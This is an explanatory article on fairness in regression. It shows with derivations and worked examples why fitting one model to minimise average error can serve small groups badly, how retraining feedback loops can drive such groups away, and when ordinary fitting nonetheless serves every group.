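# Why fitting a regression to minimise average error can fail smaller groups, and what latent-variable models can do about it

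## What least squares and maximum likelihood minimise

Regression is a statistical method for predicting one quantity, the outcome, from others, the predictors. For example, a hospital can predict a patient's medical costs from age and diagnoses, and a college can predict first-year grades from test scores. The *Linear Regression* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* mentions clinical risk scoring and demand forecasting as current uses. Analysts usually fit one formula for everyone, even though people may differ in ways that matter to the prediction.

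Least squares and maximum likelihood are the two standard ways to fit such a formula. Both choose the formula with the lowest average error over everyone in the data, and that average can be low even when predictions for a smaller group are bad. A few lines of arithmetic show that this can happen, but how often it does is an empirical question.

### Residuals, squared error and risk

Take three students who studied for 2, 4 and 6 hours and scored 52, 57 and 71 in an exam. A linear regression with one predictor has the form

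$$\hat y = b_0 + b_1 x,$$

where $x$ is the number of hours, $\hat y$ is the predicted score, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ are two numbers, the coefficients, that the fitting has to supply. Try $b_0 = 40$ and $b_1 = 5$. The predictions are then 50, 60 and 70. A residual is the observed outcome minus the predicted one, so the residuals are 2, −3 and 1. Their squares are 4, 9 and 1, and the average of the squares, the mean squared error, is about 4.67.

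Least squares picks the coefficients that make this average as small as possible. For the three students they are $b_0 = 41$ and $b_1 = 4.75$, which give residuals of 1.5, −3 and 1.5 and a mean squared error of 4.5. These coefficients lower the first student's squared error by 1.75 and raise the third's by 1.25. The average falls because the decrease is larger than the increase, regardless of which student's error rises.

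(Squaring does give badly predicted people some protection. A residual of 10 costs a hundred times as much as a residual of 1, so a few people with very large errors can pull the line a long way towards themselves. But the pull also grows with their number, and a small group is short of numbers.)

A loss is the penalty for one prediction; in least squares, this is the squared residual. The average risk is the expected loss over the whole population. As *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) points out, statistical learning uses "risk" for the expected loss of one fixed prediction rule, whereas decision theorists use it for the expected loss of a whole procedure over repeated draws of the data. Analysts don't have data on the whole population, so they can't compute the average risk exactly. Instead, they minimise the average loss on the data they have, the training data. This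 is called empirical risk minimisation, and least squares is the standard case.

### Maximum likelihood gives the same line

Statisticians often justify a fit in a way that, on its face, has nothing to do with average error. Maximum likelihood picks the coefficients under which the observed data would have been most probable. To apply it, one has to say how outcomes scatter around the line, and the usual choice is the Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every person. Write $r_i$ for person $i$'s residual, $y_i - b_0 - b_1 x_i$, and $n$ for the number of people. The derivation, which follows the University of Michigan's *Least squares as maximum Gaussian likelihood*, a course note, takes three lines:

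$$L(b_0,b_1) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{r_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

$$-\log L(b_0,b_1) = \frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2$$

$$\text{largest } L \iff \text{smallest } \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2$$

The first line multiplies the individual probability densities together because people are independent under the model. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. The term $\frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$ does not contain the coefficients, and the factor $1/2\sigma^2$ only rescales the sum, so neither affects which coefficients give the minimum.

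The EPFL course page *Supervised learning as likelihood maximization* simulates sixty points around a known line and fits them by least squares and by maximum likelihood. Both methods give an intercept of 1.3779 and a slope of 0.7625.

Everybody's squared residual counts equally because the model assumes one common variance. If each person had a known variance $\sigma_i^2$ of their own, the second line would divide each squared residual by $2\sigma_i^2$, and people with noisier outcomes would count for less.

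Here, "most likely" is no stronger a recommendation than "lowest average error", because both criteria select the same line. The Michigan note calls a model misspecified when no setting of its coefficients matches the process that generated the data. If two groups follow different lines, a model that fits a single line without distinguishing the groups is misspecified in this sense. Maximum likelihood still returns the line with the lowest average squared error.

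Many outcomes are of the yes-or-no kind: a borrower defaults or does not, a patient returns to hospital or does not. Logistic regression handles these by predicting a probability,

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_i)}},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. With $y_i = 1$ for yes and $y_i = 0$ for no, the negative log-likelihood is

$$-\log L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

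Maximum likelihood for logistic regression minimises the average of each person's log loss over the training data, as lecture slides from the University of Washington show. If the model gives a borrower a 90% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the loss is $-\log 0.9$, about 0.11. If the borrower repays, it is $-\log 0.1$, about 2.30. Least squares also minimises an average, but of squared errors. For logistic regression, no general formula gives the coefficients directly, so a computer has to search for them step by step.

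### The average as a weighted sum of group risks

Now suppose the people in the data fall into two groups, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ members. Splitting the sum of squared residuals by group gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{all}} r_i^2 \;=\; \frac{n_1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{group 1}} r_i^2\right) + \frac{n_2}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n_2}\sum_{\text{group 2}} r_i^2\right).$$

Each bracket holds the mean squared error within one group, and the fraction in front of it is that group's share of the data. The same step for the whole population gives

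$$R = a_1R_1 + a_2R_2 .$$

The average risk is $R = a_1 R_1 + a_2 R_2$, where the group risks $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the expected losses among the members of each group, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the groups' population shares, which add up to 1. *Representation Matters* (2021) states this identity for any number of groups, provided they do not overlap and together cover everybody. It holds for any model, whether a straight line or a neural network, for squared error or log loss, and whether or not anybody recorded the groups.

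The whole critique of average-error fitting rests on this identity, so it is worth being slow about what it implies. The only thing that determines how much a group's error matters is the group's size. If group 1 makes up 90% of the population and group 2 makes up 10%, then lowering $R_1$ by one unit is worth as much as lowering $R_2$ by nine. A fitting method that minimises $R$ will accept up to nine units of extra error in the smaller group to save one unit in the larger, if the model offers such a trade. (When the data come from a sample that over- or under-represents a group, the weights are the shares in the sample.)

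Because losses are never negative here, the identity also implies that $R_2$ is at most $R/a_2$. If the small group has a 5% share, its risk can be up to twenty times the average. A low $R$ therefore limits the large group's risk much more tightly than the small group's.

The same problem affects measures of uncertainty. The maximum likelihood estimate of $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared residual over everyone, which is the average of the two groups' mean squared residuals, weighted by their shares of the data. If group 2 has larger errors, a margin of error calculated from this single $\sigma$ will be too narrow for group 2 and somewhat too wide for everyone else.

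Minimising the average does have an advantage, though. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives a short proof that, compared with the minimiser of $R$, no other model in the same class can lower one group's risk without raising another's. Suppose a model had a risk no higher in any group and strictly lower in at least one. Its average risk, weighted by each group's share, would then be below the minimum, which is impossible. Helping the smaller group without changing the kind of model therefore means accepting a higher error for some other group.

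This result limits complaints about averaging, but less than it may seem to. The proof works for any positive weights. If a model minimises $\tfrac12R_1 + \tfrac12R_2$, no other model in its class can lower one group's risk without raising the other's, so the proof is no reason to prefer population shares to equal weights. The proof also compares only models of one class. A richer model, with terms that depend on the group, might lower both risks. A *pooled fit* is a single model without such terms, fitted to all the groups together.

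### The early statements of the critique

The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) traces worries about unfair prediction to work on educational and employment tests after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Much of that work was about regression, because the tests were used to predict continuous outcomes. The work ended without agreement on what fairness meant.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt brought the argument about averages to a general audience in *How big data is unfair* (2014). He disputed the belief that learning algorithms are fair by default because equations have nothing to do with skin colour. He argued that unfairness comes partly from prejudice already in the data, but that it would persist even with unbiased data, for two reasons that are easy to confuse.

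One problem is sample size, which more data can fix. Predictions generally improve with more data, and there is less data about minorities, so predictions about them tend to be worse where the majority's pattern doesn't apply to them. The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of people in a group, not their proportion. Minorities have proportionately less data "by definition", as Hardt says, but a group with a 1% share of a hundred million records still has a million.

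The other reason is that the relationship between a predictor and the outcome may differ between the majority and a minority, or even reverse, and then more data of the same kind do not help. Hardt's example is a social network that tries to tell real user names from fake ones. A rare name is a typical sign of a fake profile among white Americans, but it is ordinary in some ethnic groups, where names are far more diverse.

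Hardt then noted that a 5% error rate could reflect unavoidable noise, or could mean that the classifier is wrong about half of the ethnic names and right about all the others. An analyst who sees only the overall figure cannot tell which is the case. In the second case, $R_1 = 0$ and $R_2 = 0.5$ in the weighted sum, so an average of 0.05 requires $a_2 = 0.1$, which means the group makes up a tenth of the users.

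Barocas and Selbst made a legal version of the argument in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), an essay on American antidiscrimination law that the *California Law Review* published in 2016. Most of the essay concerns other problems, such as algorithms that learn to repeat the prejudice in past decisions. They make the argument closest to Hardt's most clearly in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), which they prepared together for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Suppose an employer has few older employees who excel at a job, and their credentials differ from those of the many younger employees who also excel. A model trained on these records is unlikely to value the older employees' qualities as much as the younger ones'. Barocas and Selbst add that the details an employer collects may be enough to sort the majority reliably but too coarse for a disadvantaged group,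 and that the employer may not want to pay for finer ones.

They also distinguish models that discriminate because they are "too good" from those that discriminate because they are "not good enough". A "too good" model accurately picks up a real but unequal distribution of some trait. A pooled fit that mispredicts a minority is "not good enough".

By 2018 the point was standard in lists of causes of unfairness. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) illustrates it with a majority population that hires tutors for the SAT, the American college entrance test, takes the test several times and reports only the best score. The same score then means something different in a minority that does none of this. The survey's conclusion is that if a group-blind classifier cannot fit both populations optimally, "it will fit the majority population". This is a little too strong for least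 squares, because the pooled line usually lies between the two groups' own best lines, nearer to the majority's. The conclusion also depends on one classifier being unable to fit both populations optimally, and Hardt himself grants that when the groups form one homogeneous population, additional samples may benefit both.

The harm at issue here is unequal *accuracy*, meaning that predictions miss by more, on average, for one group than for another. This differs from unequal predictions, since a model can predict lower scores for one group than for another and be equally accurate about both. Unequal decisions arise when someone acts on the predictions, for instance by setting a cutoff for loans, and one group receives less. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the open-source package Fairlearn, likewise lists quality-of-service harms separately from allocation harms. The distinctions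 matter because a remedy for one problem can fail to fix another, and some formal criteria of fairness are mathematically incompatible.

Measuring accuracy requires a record of the outcome, and comparing it across groups requires knowing who belongs to which group. Often this information is missing. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes and that the analyst infers from things people can observe. For example, a teacher can't observe a pupil's grasp of fractions directly, so she infers it from test answers. Group membership can be latent, as in Hardt's example, where the social network may have no record of its users' ethnicity. The outcome can also be latent. Barocas and Selbst observe that employers want to find "good" employees and have to choose a measurable property to stand in for "good" before they can fit a model.

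## How one shared fit costs the smaller group more

The weighted sum of group risks shows that a pooled fit can neglect a small group. The simplest case for calculating how unequal the errors become is a model with no predictors.

### One number for everyone

Suppose ninety people have an outcome of 0, ten people have an outcome of 10, and we must predict the same number for all of them. Least squares picks the mean, which is 1. Each member of the majority then has a squared error of 1, and each member of the minority has a squared error of 81. The average squared error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9, which is far from the error for anyone in either group.

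The same thing happens with any two groups. If their means are a distance $d$ apart, the pooled mean lies $a_2d$ from the majority's mean and $a_1d$ from the minority's. Apart from the scatter within each group, the majority's risk is $a_2^2d^2$ and the minority's is $a_1^2d^2$, which is $(a_1/a_2)^2$ times as large. That factor is 81 when the shares are 90% and 10%, and 9,801 when they are 99% and 1%.

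A prediction of 5 would give everyone the same squared error, 25, and raise the average risk from 9 to 25. This isn't obviously better, because it would increase the absolute error from 1 to 5 for ninety people in order to reduce it from 9 to 5 for ten.

Minimising absolute error leaves the minority worse off than minimising squared error does. With squared error, the best prediction is 1, where ten people who are 9 away balance ninety who are 1 away. With absolute error, each person has the same influence on the prediction, however far away they are. Raising the prediction from 0 to 1 adds 90 units to the majority's total error and removes only 10 from the minority's, so the best prediction is the median, 0. The majority then has no error, and each person in the minority has an error of 10. The result would be the same with 51 people in the majority and 49 in the minority.

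Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this pattern *representation disparity*. Average risk is low even though worst-group risk is high, because the badly served group is too small to raise the average much. The examples they cite include face recognition, part-of-speech tagging and automatic video captioning.

### One slope for everyone

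When the model includes a predictor $x$, how widely a group's members are spread along $x$ matters as well as the group's share. Let the outcome in group $k$ follow a line with slope $\beta_k$, and let $v_k$ be the variance of $x$ within that group. Assume that $x$ has the same mean in both groups, and measure it from that mean. Assume also that the two lines have the same intercept, so they cross at the mean and differ only in slope.

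If the pooled line has slope $b$, it misses group $k$'s own line by $(\beta_k-b)x$ at the point $x$. The average of the square of that is $(\beta_k-b)^2v_k$. This is the group's excess error, the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds what its own line would give. Least squares minimises the sum of the excess errors weighted by share, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_k a_kv_k(\beta_k-b)=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b=\frac{a_1v_1\beta_1+a_2v_2\beta_2}{a_1v_1+a_2v_2}.$$

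The pooled slope is the average of the group slopes, weighted by each group's share of the data times its variance of $x$. If two groups have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, slopes of 1 and 3, and the same variance $v$, the pooled slope is 1.2. The table shows the effect of a larger variance in the minority group.

| Minority's variance of $x$ | Pooled slope | Majority's excess error | Minority's excess error |
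|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 1.2 | $0.04v$ | $3.24v$ |
| $9v$ | 2.0 | $1v$ | $9v$ |
| $81v$ | 2.8 | $3.24v$ | $3.24v$ |

In the second row the minority has as much influence as the majority, since 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9, and the pooled slope lies exactly halfway between the two group slopes. Yet the minority's excess error is nine times the majority's, and larger than it was before. The spread that gives the minority more influence also makes every unit of error in the slope more expensive for it, because more of its members are far from the mean, where the lines diverge. With these shares, a ninefold variance is in fact the worst case for the minority. The two excess errors become equal only when its variance is 81 times the majority's. (A model with a separate slope for each group would remove both excess errors, given enough data to estimate the slopes.)

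The formula is a simple relative of one that economists use for regressions with control variables. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) explains that such a regression averages the slopes found at different values of the controls, with more weight where the predictor varies more. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives the version for a yes-or-no predictor, such as whether someone received a treatment, and credits it to Angrist (1998). If a fraction $p$ of the people in a cell of similar people received the treatment, the variance in that cell is $p(1-p)$. Suppose one cell holds 90% of the people and 1% of them received the treatment, while the other holds 10% and half of them did. The small cell then gets about 74% of the weight.

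Least squares can give a smaller group more weight when estimating an effect, though this doesn't mean the model predicts that group well. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?*, 13% of job postings are remote, and least squares puts a weight of 0.81 on the effect of remote work for those postings and only 0.19 on the effect for the other 87%. Estimating the effect for remote postings means comparing them with predictions from a line fitted to the non-remote postings, which provide plenty of data. *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* (2018) gives a similar explanation, that least squares favours the comparison it can estimate more precisely. This regression isn't a pooled fit, because it includes a term for being remote.

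The table assumes that both groups have the same mean of $x$. If the means differ, the pooled slope also reflects the gap between the group averages and can fall outside the range between the two group slopes.

### Noise lowers a group's influence further

A likelihood that allows for different noise variances counts noisier people for less. If group $k$ has noise variance $\sigma_k^2$, its weight in the pooled slope becomes

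$$\frac{a_kv_k}{\sigma_k^2}.$$

If the spreads are equal again, with $v=1$ in both groups, but the noise variance is 1 in the majority and 4 in the minority, the weights become 0.9 and 0.025. The slope then falls from 1.2 to 1.05, and the minority's excess error rises from 3.24 to 3.79.

This weighting is a good idea when both groups have the same slope, because noisy observations carry less information about it. It causes problems when the model wrongly assumes a common slope. A group's influence on the shared fit then depends on its share of the data, its spread and its noise, and a headcount measures only its share.

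The problem gets worse if the analyst also has to estimate each group's noise variance. Even if the true variance is 1 in both groups, the pooled line misses the minority, and the fit can only attribute the large residuals to noise. The larger estimated variance lowers the minority's weight, which moves the line further away and makes the residuals larger still. The estimates settle at a slope of about 1.05 again, with a noise variance of 4.8 for the minority. An analyst could easily conclude that the minority is hard to predict, when its own line would predict it just as well as the majority's line predicts the majority.

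Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found a similar spiral in networks that predict both a mean and a variance for every input. They trained one on a simple sine curve with very little noise. After ten million updates it had not fitted the whole curve, whereas training on squared error reached the best fit in a hundred thousand. Regions fitted badly early on received high variance estimates and counted for less and less in later updates. On a dataset about moving objects, the points that had little influence on likelihood training were the most important ones, where objects interacted.

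A flexible network can fit the whole curve, so the true curve also maximises the likelihood, and the low weights only stop training from reaching it. But with a single shared slope, the best solution itself depends on the low weight. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) proposes that a model predicting both a mean and a variance should have a mean squared error no worse than that of the same model fitted for the mean alone. This test would detect the failed fit to the sine curve. But it uses the average error over all the data, and the fit can get worse for a small group without changing that average much.

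### Refitting on the users who stay

So far the shares have been fixed. Many companies refit their models again and again on data from their current users, and users who get bad predictions may leave. Hashimoto and colleagues studied what happens then. In their model, the expected number of users from group $k$ changes from one round to the next according to

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\!\left(R_k^{(t)}\right)+b_k .$$

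Here $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $R_k^{(t)}$ is the group's risk under the current model, and $b_k$ is its number of newcomers per round. The retention function $\nu$ gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as risk rises. After each round the company refits the model to its current users, so each group's weight is its share of those users.

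Suppose the risk $R$ is a group's error rate, the fraction of its users who stay each round is $\nu(R)=1-R$, and 1,000 newcomers join per round. With a constant error rate of 10%, the group settles at 10,000 users, because departures then equal arrivals. With an error rate of 20%, it settles at 5,000. Having fewer users gives the group less weight in the next fit, which tends to raise its error rate again.

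Starting with equal groups is no protection. In Hashimoto and colleagues' simplest example, the outcomes are −1 in one group and 1 in the other, the model predicts a single number under squared error, and $\nu(R)=e^{-R}$. With equal numbers of users and newcomers, the prediction is 0, both groups have a risk of 1, and nothing changes from round to round. But suppose that chance makes one group slightly larger, with a share of $\tfrac12+\delta$:

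- The refitted mean moves to $2\delta$, towards the larger group.
- The larger group's risk falls to about $1-4\delta$, and the smaller group's rises to about $1+4\delta$.
- The larger group was already bigger than its equal-split size by a proportion $2\delta$, and it now also keeps proportionally more of its users, by $4\delta$. Its surplus among the users who stay is therefore about $6\delta$.
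- Only a fraction $1/e$ of users stay, and equal numbers of newcomers replace the rest, so the surplus among all users is $6\delta/e\approx2.2\delta$.

The surplus has grown from $2\delta$ to $2.2\delta$, or by about 10%. While it is small, it doubles in about seven rounds. The general condition in the paper gives the same verdict. The equal solution is unstable if a number that measures how strongly the refitting moves the group risks exceeds a number that measures how well the user population resists such changes. In this example,

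$$4 \;>\; \frac{1-\nu(1)}{-\nu'(1)/2}=2(e-1)\approx 3.4 .$$

In the long run, the prediction approaches the larger group's outcome. The smaller group's risk approaches 4, and only about 2% of its users stay from one round to the next.

The margin between 4 and 3.4 is narrow, and changing the retention function can reverse the outcome in an unexpected direction. If users react twice as strongly to errors, so that $\nu(R)=e^{-2R}$, the right-hand side rises to about 6.4 and the equal solution becomes stable, because so few users stay that each round's data come mostly from newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers. When users are more patient, small imbalances can build up. With absolute error, no retention function makes the equal solution stable, because the median jumps to the larger group as soon as the groups differ in size.

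The paper's simulation uses a less artificial model. Two clusters of users each start with 1,000 members and gain 1,000 newcomers per round, and a logistic regression sorts users into two classes. One boundary works well for both clusters, and the first fits find it. However, each cluster also has a slightly better boundary of its own, which does no better than a coin toss on the other cluster. Random fluctuations eventually leave one cluster with slightly fewer users, the boundary shifts towards the other's optimum, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data come from the losing cluster. In most of the ten runs, its accuracy dropped quickly after about round 300. (A robust method from the same paper, which gives more weight to badly served users, kept accuracy at about 80%.)

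### Later work on long-run effects

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, proved that this drift is not peculiar to a few examples. If a group's retention falls whenever its share falls, then a group that starts to lose share keeps losing it. The process ends with a ratio of group sizes equal to

$$\frac{b_1}{b_2}\cdot\frac{1-\nu_2}{1-\nu_1},$$

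where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the final retention rates. Small differences in retention add up: with equal arrivals, retention rates of 95% and 90% leave one group twice the size of the other.

They also tested whether common fairness constraints prevent the drift. Requiring equal rates of positive decisions or equal false positive rates did not prevent it. Requiring equal loss did, if loss is what makes people leave. If people leave because of rejections instead, the company would have to equalise something else, so it needs to know why its users leave.

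Does the repeated refitting at least settle down? According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), earlier theory shows that it does for well-behaved losses when the model has only a small influence on its own future data. But settling down is compatible with losing a group. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, give an example with squared error, outcomes of 1 and 0, and starting shares of 0.7 and 0.3. In each round, a tenth of the difference between the two group risks moves from the worse-served group's share to the other's. If the model always fits the current shares, the larger group's lead over one half grows by a fifth per round, and the smaller group is gone by the sixth. That outcome is perfectly stable. (They also construct a case in which a robust reweighting, repeated every round, swings between two models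 forever.)

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold for how large one group's share of users can be before the other group leaves a recommender system. The system guesses from a user's features whether they prefer popular or niche items. It fits its guesses by squared error, and users visit more often after a correct guess. In the main simulation, the niche users left once the popular group's share passed 35%, so they disappeared even when the two groups were equal in size. The threshold depends on how similar the two groups' features are. When the groups' average features point in sufficiently opposite directions, both groups stay, whatever their shares. The threshold also changes as people leave. In one simulation, the system at first moved towards keeping both groups, then reversed and lost the niche users.

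All of these models have a single service, and people who leave it disappear from the data. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, let people choose between several services, each of which refits to the users it has. Each group then tends to end up with one service, and the total risk over all groups never rises along the way. They illustrated this with six racial groups in Californian census data, the smallest with a share of 1.2%, and three services that predicted commuting times by least squares. Competition can therefore help a small group that a single service would serve badly, but it isn't guaranteed to. Even the arrangement with the lowest total risk can leave one group with an arbitrarily high risk, and in a simulation with fifty groups, some were worse off after new services entered.

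A feedback loop can form even if nobody leaves. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that when language models train repeatedly on model-generated text, demographic disparities grow well before the usual signs of decline appear, even while the models' general ability to predict text is improving.

Decisions can also change the people they affect. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo study lenders whose loans affect borrowers' later credit scores. Giving more weight to fairness looks more expensive on existing data but can cost the lender less once the scores have responded. One condition is that disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point become less costly to the lender if it lends to them than if it rejects them. They also warn that lenders that count only errors may gain because applicants' qualifications have declined,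 so a lender's gain doesn't prove that borrowers are better off.

### Whether badly served people leave

The retention models all assume that errors drive people away. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this mechanism a sampling feedback loop and gives the example of non-native speakers who stop using speech products. The direct evidence is more limited than the theory. Hashimoto and colleagues asked about 1,000 online workers to retype tweets with the help of an autocomplete system and then say whether they would use it again. Some workers got tweets in African-American English and others in standard American English. The researchers used the resulting retention rates to simulate the long run. But the workers stated an intention after one short task, and they retyped assigned tweets instead of writing in their own way.

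Shashidhar and colleagues had records of real departures from a commercial music platform with about 410 million interactions. Close to half of the users who mostly played niche music stopped using the service for at least 30 days, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. This fits the theory well, but the two kinds of listener may differ in other ways that affect how long they stay, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of bad recommendations.

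*Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) followed drivers on a different kind of online platform, where minority drivers faced discrimination, and found that they were less likely to leave than other drivers, though there was no clear difference among new drivers. This does not refute the retention models, because the drivers' disadvantage came from other people's choices, not from a model's prediction errors. But it shows that a disadvantaged group may stay, perhaps because its members have fewer good alternatives. The unequal errors in a single fit do not depend on how users behave, but their amplification over time does, and a company can check that behaviour in its own records.

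## When minimising the average serves every group

In the example with ninety people whose outcome is 0 and ten whose outcome is 10, the smaller group does badly because the model has only one number to offer. Suppose the model may also use a variable $g$ that is 1 for members of the smaller group and 0 for everyone else, so that it predicts $b_0+b_1g$. The average squared error becomes

$$0.9\,b_0^2+0.1\,(10-b_0-b_1)^2 .$$

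Least squares gives $b_0=0$ and $b_1=10$, with zero error for both groups. The group shares of 0.9 and 0.1 no longer affect the fit, because the model can lower one group's error without raising the other's.

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* Under two conditions, empirical risk minimisation already attains the lowest possible worst-group risk on the training data, so minimax fitting, which minimises that risk directly, cannot lower it further. This is a serious reply to the critique of averages because many modern models nearly meet both conditions.

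### Recoverability, expressiveness and the proof

Recoverability means that the features determine who belongs to which group. For each group $k$, the model class must contain a function $A_k(x)$ that equals 1 for every member of the group in the training data and 0 for everyone else. This holds if group membership is itself one of the features.

Expressiveness means that the class can use one model for a group and another for everybody else. If $f$ and $h$ are in the class, then so is

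$$e(x)=A_k(x)\,h(x)+\big(1-A_k(x)\big)\,f(x).$$

The proof is by contradiction. Let $f$ be the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, and suppose some other model $h$ has a lower average loss on group $k$. Let $e$ be the model built from $f$ and $h$ as above. It has the same losses as $h$ inside group $k$ and the same losses as $f$ outside it, so its average loss over everyone is lower than that of $f$. By expressiveness, $e$ is also in the class, which contradicts the choice of $f$. So no such $h$ can exist.

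It follows that $f$ fits every group as well as any model in the class could fit that group alone. This is true whatever the group's size, even for ten people in a million. There is no trade-off between groups, because no other model in the class could lower any group's training error.

An analyst can easily meet one condition and miss the other. In the example with two groups, the slopes are 1 and 3, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and both groups have the same mean and variance of $x$. Adding $g$ to the regression as a column makes the groups recoverable, but it only gives each group its own intercept. The shared slope is still 1.2, and the minority's excess error is still $3.24v$. The model also needs the product $gx$, which gives each group its own slope. A decision tree, which sorts people by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, can fit each group separately by splitting on group first, provided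 it has enough levels left for the other features. Singh and colleagues also count neural networks and random forests (averages of many deep trees) as expressive enough, though they concede that this is hard to verify for any particular model.

If the group attribute is missing but the other features identify, say, 70% of a group with no false positives, ordinary fitting serves those 70% as well as the group's own best model would. The theorem guarantees nothing for the remaining 30%. Group membership does not need to be recoverable if it carries no information about the outcome beyond what the features already carry. The best prediction for a given set of features is then the same in every group, and a sufficiently flexible model can find it. Hardt's example does not meet this condition, because what a rare name indicates depends on the group.

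Groups that depend on the outcome itself, such as "borrowers who default", also fall outside the theorem, because their members can't be identified from the features in advance. Singh and colleagues note that earlier experiments found clear gains from minimax fitting mainly in cases like these. If groups overlap, as race and sex do, the analyst has to treat every combination as a separate group, and some of these will be very small.

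### Tests on real data

Singh and colleagues checked whether the result holds in practice by training five kinds of model on 36 datasets, with the group attribute among the features. They tested whether ordinary fitting's worst-group accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of minimax fitting or a separate model for each group. They chose this test because failing to find a difference with an ordinary significance test does not show that there is none. On people held out from training, they could rule out a gap of one point or more in both comparisons, for all five kinds of model.

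The results were weaker for log loss, which also penalises misplaced confidence and where the tests could not rule out that minimising the average did meaningfully worse than minimax fitting for logistic regression or for a decision tree with eight levels. Expressiveness seemed to matter, as the theorem implies. On accuracy, trees with four or eight levels matched minimax fitting to within a percentage point, but the test could not establish a match for trees with two levels.

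The experiment is less decisive than its 36 datasets might suggest. Twenty-four of them come from the American Community Survey and cover three prediction tasks in four states, with people grouped by either sex or race. The minimax method also had no guarantee of finding the best solution for neural networks, and its accuracy with them was sometimes very low, so matching it there is weak evidence for minimising the average.

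*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) reports a larger comparison of more than 340,000 model configurations on eight datasets. It tested ensembles of decision trees, trained in the ordinary way, against fairness methods and against distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a stated limit. The tree ensembles matched or beat the specialised methods on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap between groups. Another method had higher worst-group accuracy on only two datasets, and neither difference was statistically significant.

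However, the robust methods in this comparison all used neural networks, because their training requires a model whose predictions change smoothly with its parameters, and those of trees don't. Neural networks tend to do worse than trees on data in tables. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an analyst with such data should try trees first, but it doesn't separate the effect of minimising the average from the effect of using trees. For comparisons among neural networks, Singh and colleagues cite Pfohl and colleagues (2022), who studied groups of patients, and Zong and colleagues (2023), who studied medical images. Minimax methods did not outperform ordinary training in either study.

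A more recent test, in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025), had the opposite result. It also used American Community Survey data, but the model had to infer the groups. As the training objective moved in steps from average error to pure worst-group error, worst-group performance improved and overall performance hardly fell. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because recoverability can fail when nobody has recorded the groups.

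*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) still argues against minimising the average error for patients who have had different combinations of medical tests. A patient's record shows which tests they had, so these groups are perfectly recoverable. One reason given is that each group's share of the training data reflects how often doctors happened to order that combination, which may change. Such a change doesn't affect how well a model fits each group if it already fits every group as well as possible. The other reason, that rare combinations have little data, is harder to dismiss.

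### Calibration as a by-product

Ordinary fitting also tends to make a model calibrated for each group, which many people regard as a form of fairness. A model that predicts probabilities is calibrated for a group if its predictions match the group's actual rates. For example, 30% of the members who get a prediction of 30% should turn out to have the outcome. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves that a model whose average risk is close to the lowest possible must be close to calibrated for each group, even if calibration was not a training objective.

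For squared error, the argument is short. Let $f$ be the model's prediction and $f^*$ the best possible prediction given both the features and the group. The excess risk of the model, $R(f)-R(f^*)$, equals the average of $(f-f^*)^2$ over everyone. Group $k$ contributes its share $a_k$ times its own average, so that average is at most the excess risk divided by $a_k$. The calibration gap is the average distance between the prediction and the actual rate among group members with the same prediction. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within this rate, so the gap is no larger than the typical size of $f-f^*$:

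$$\text{calibration gap in group } k \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{R(f)-R(f^*)}{a_k}} .$$

(The paper's bound has an extra factor of 2 and also covers other losses and a related criterion.) With an excess risk of 0.001, the gap is at most about 0.03 for a group with a 90% share and 0.1 for one with a 10% share. As with average risk, the guarantee is weaker for the smaller group.

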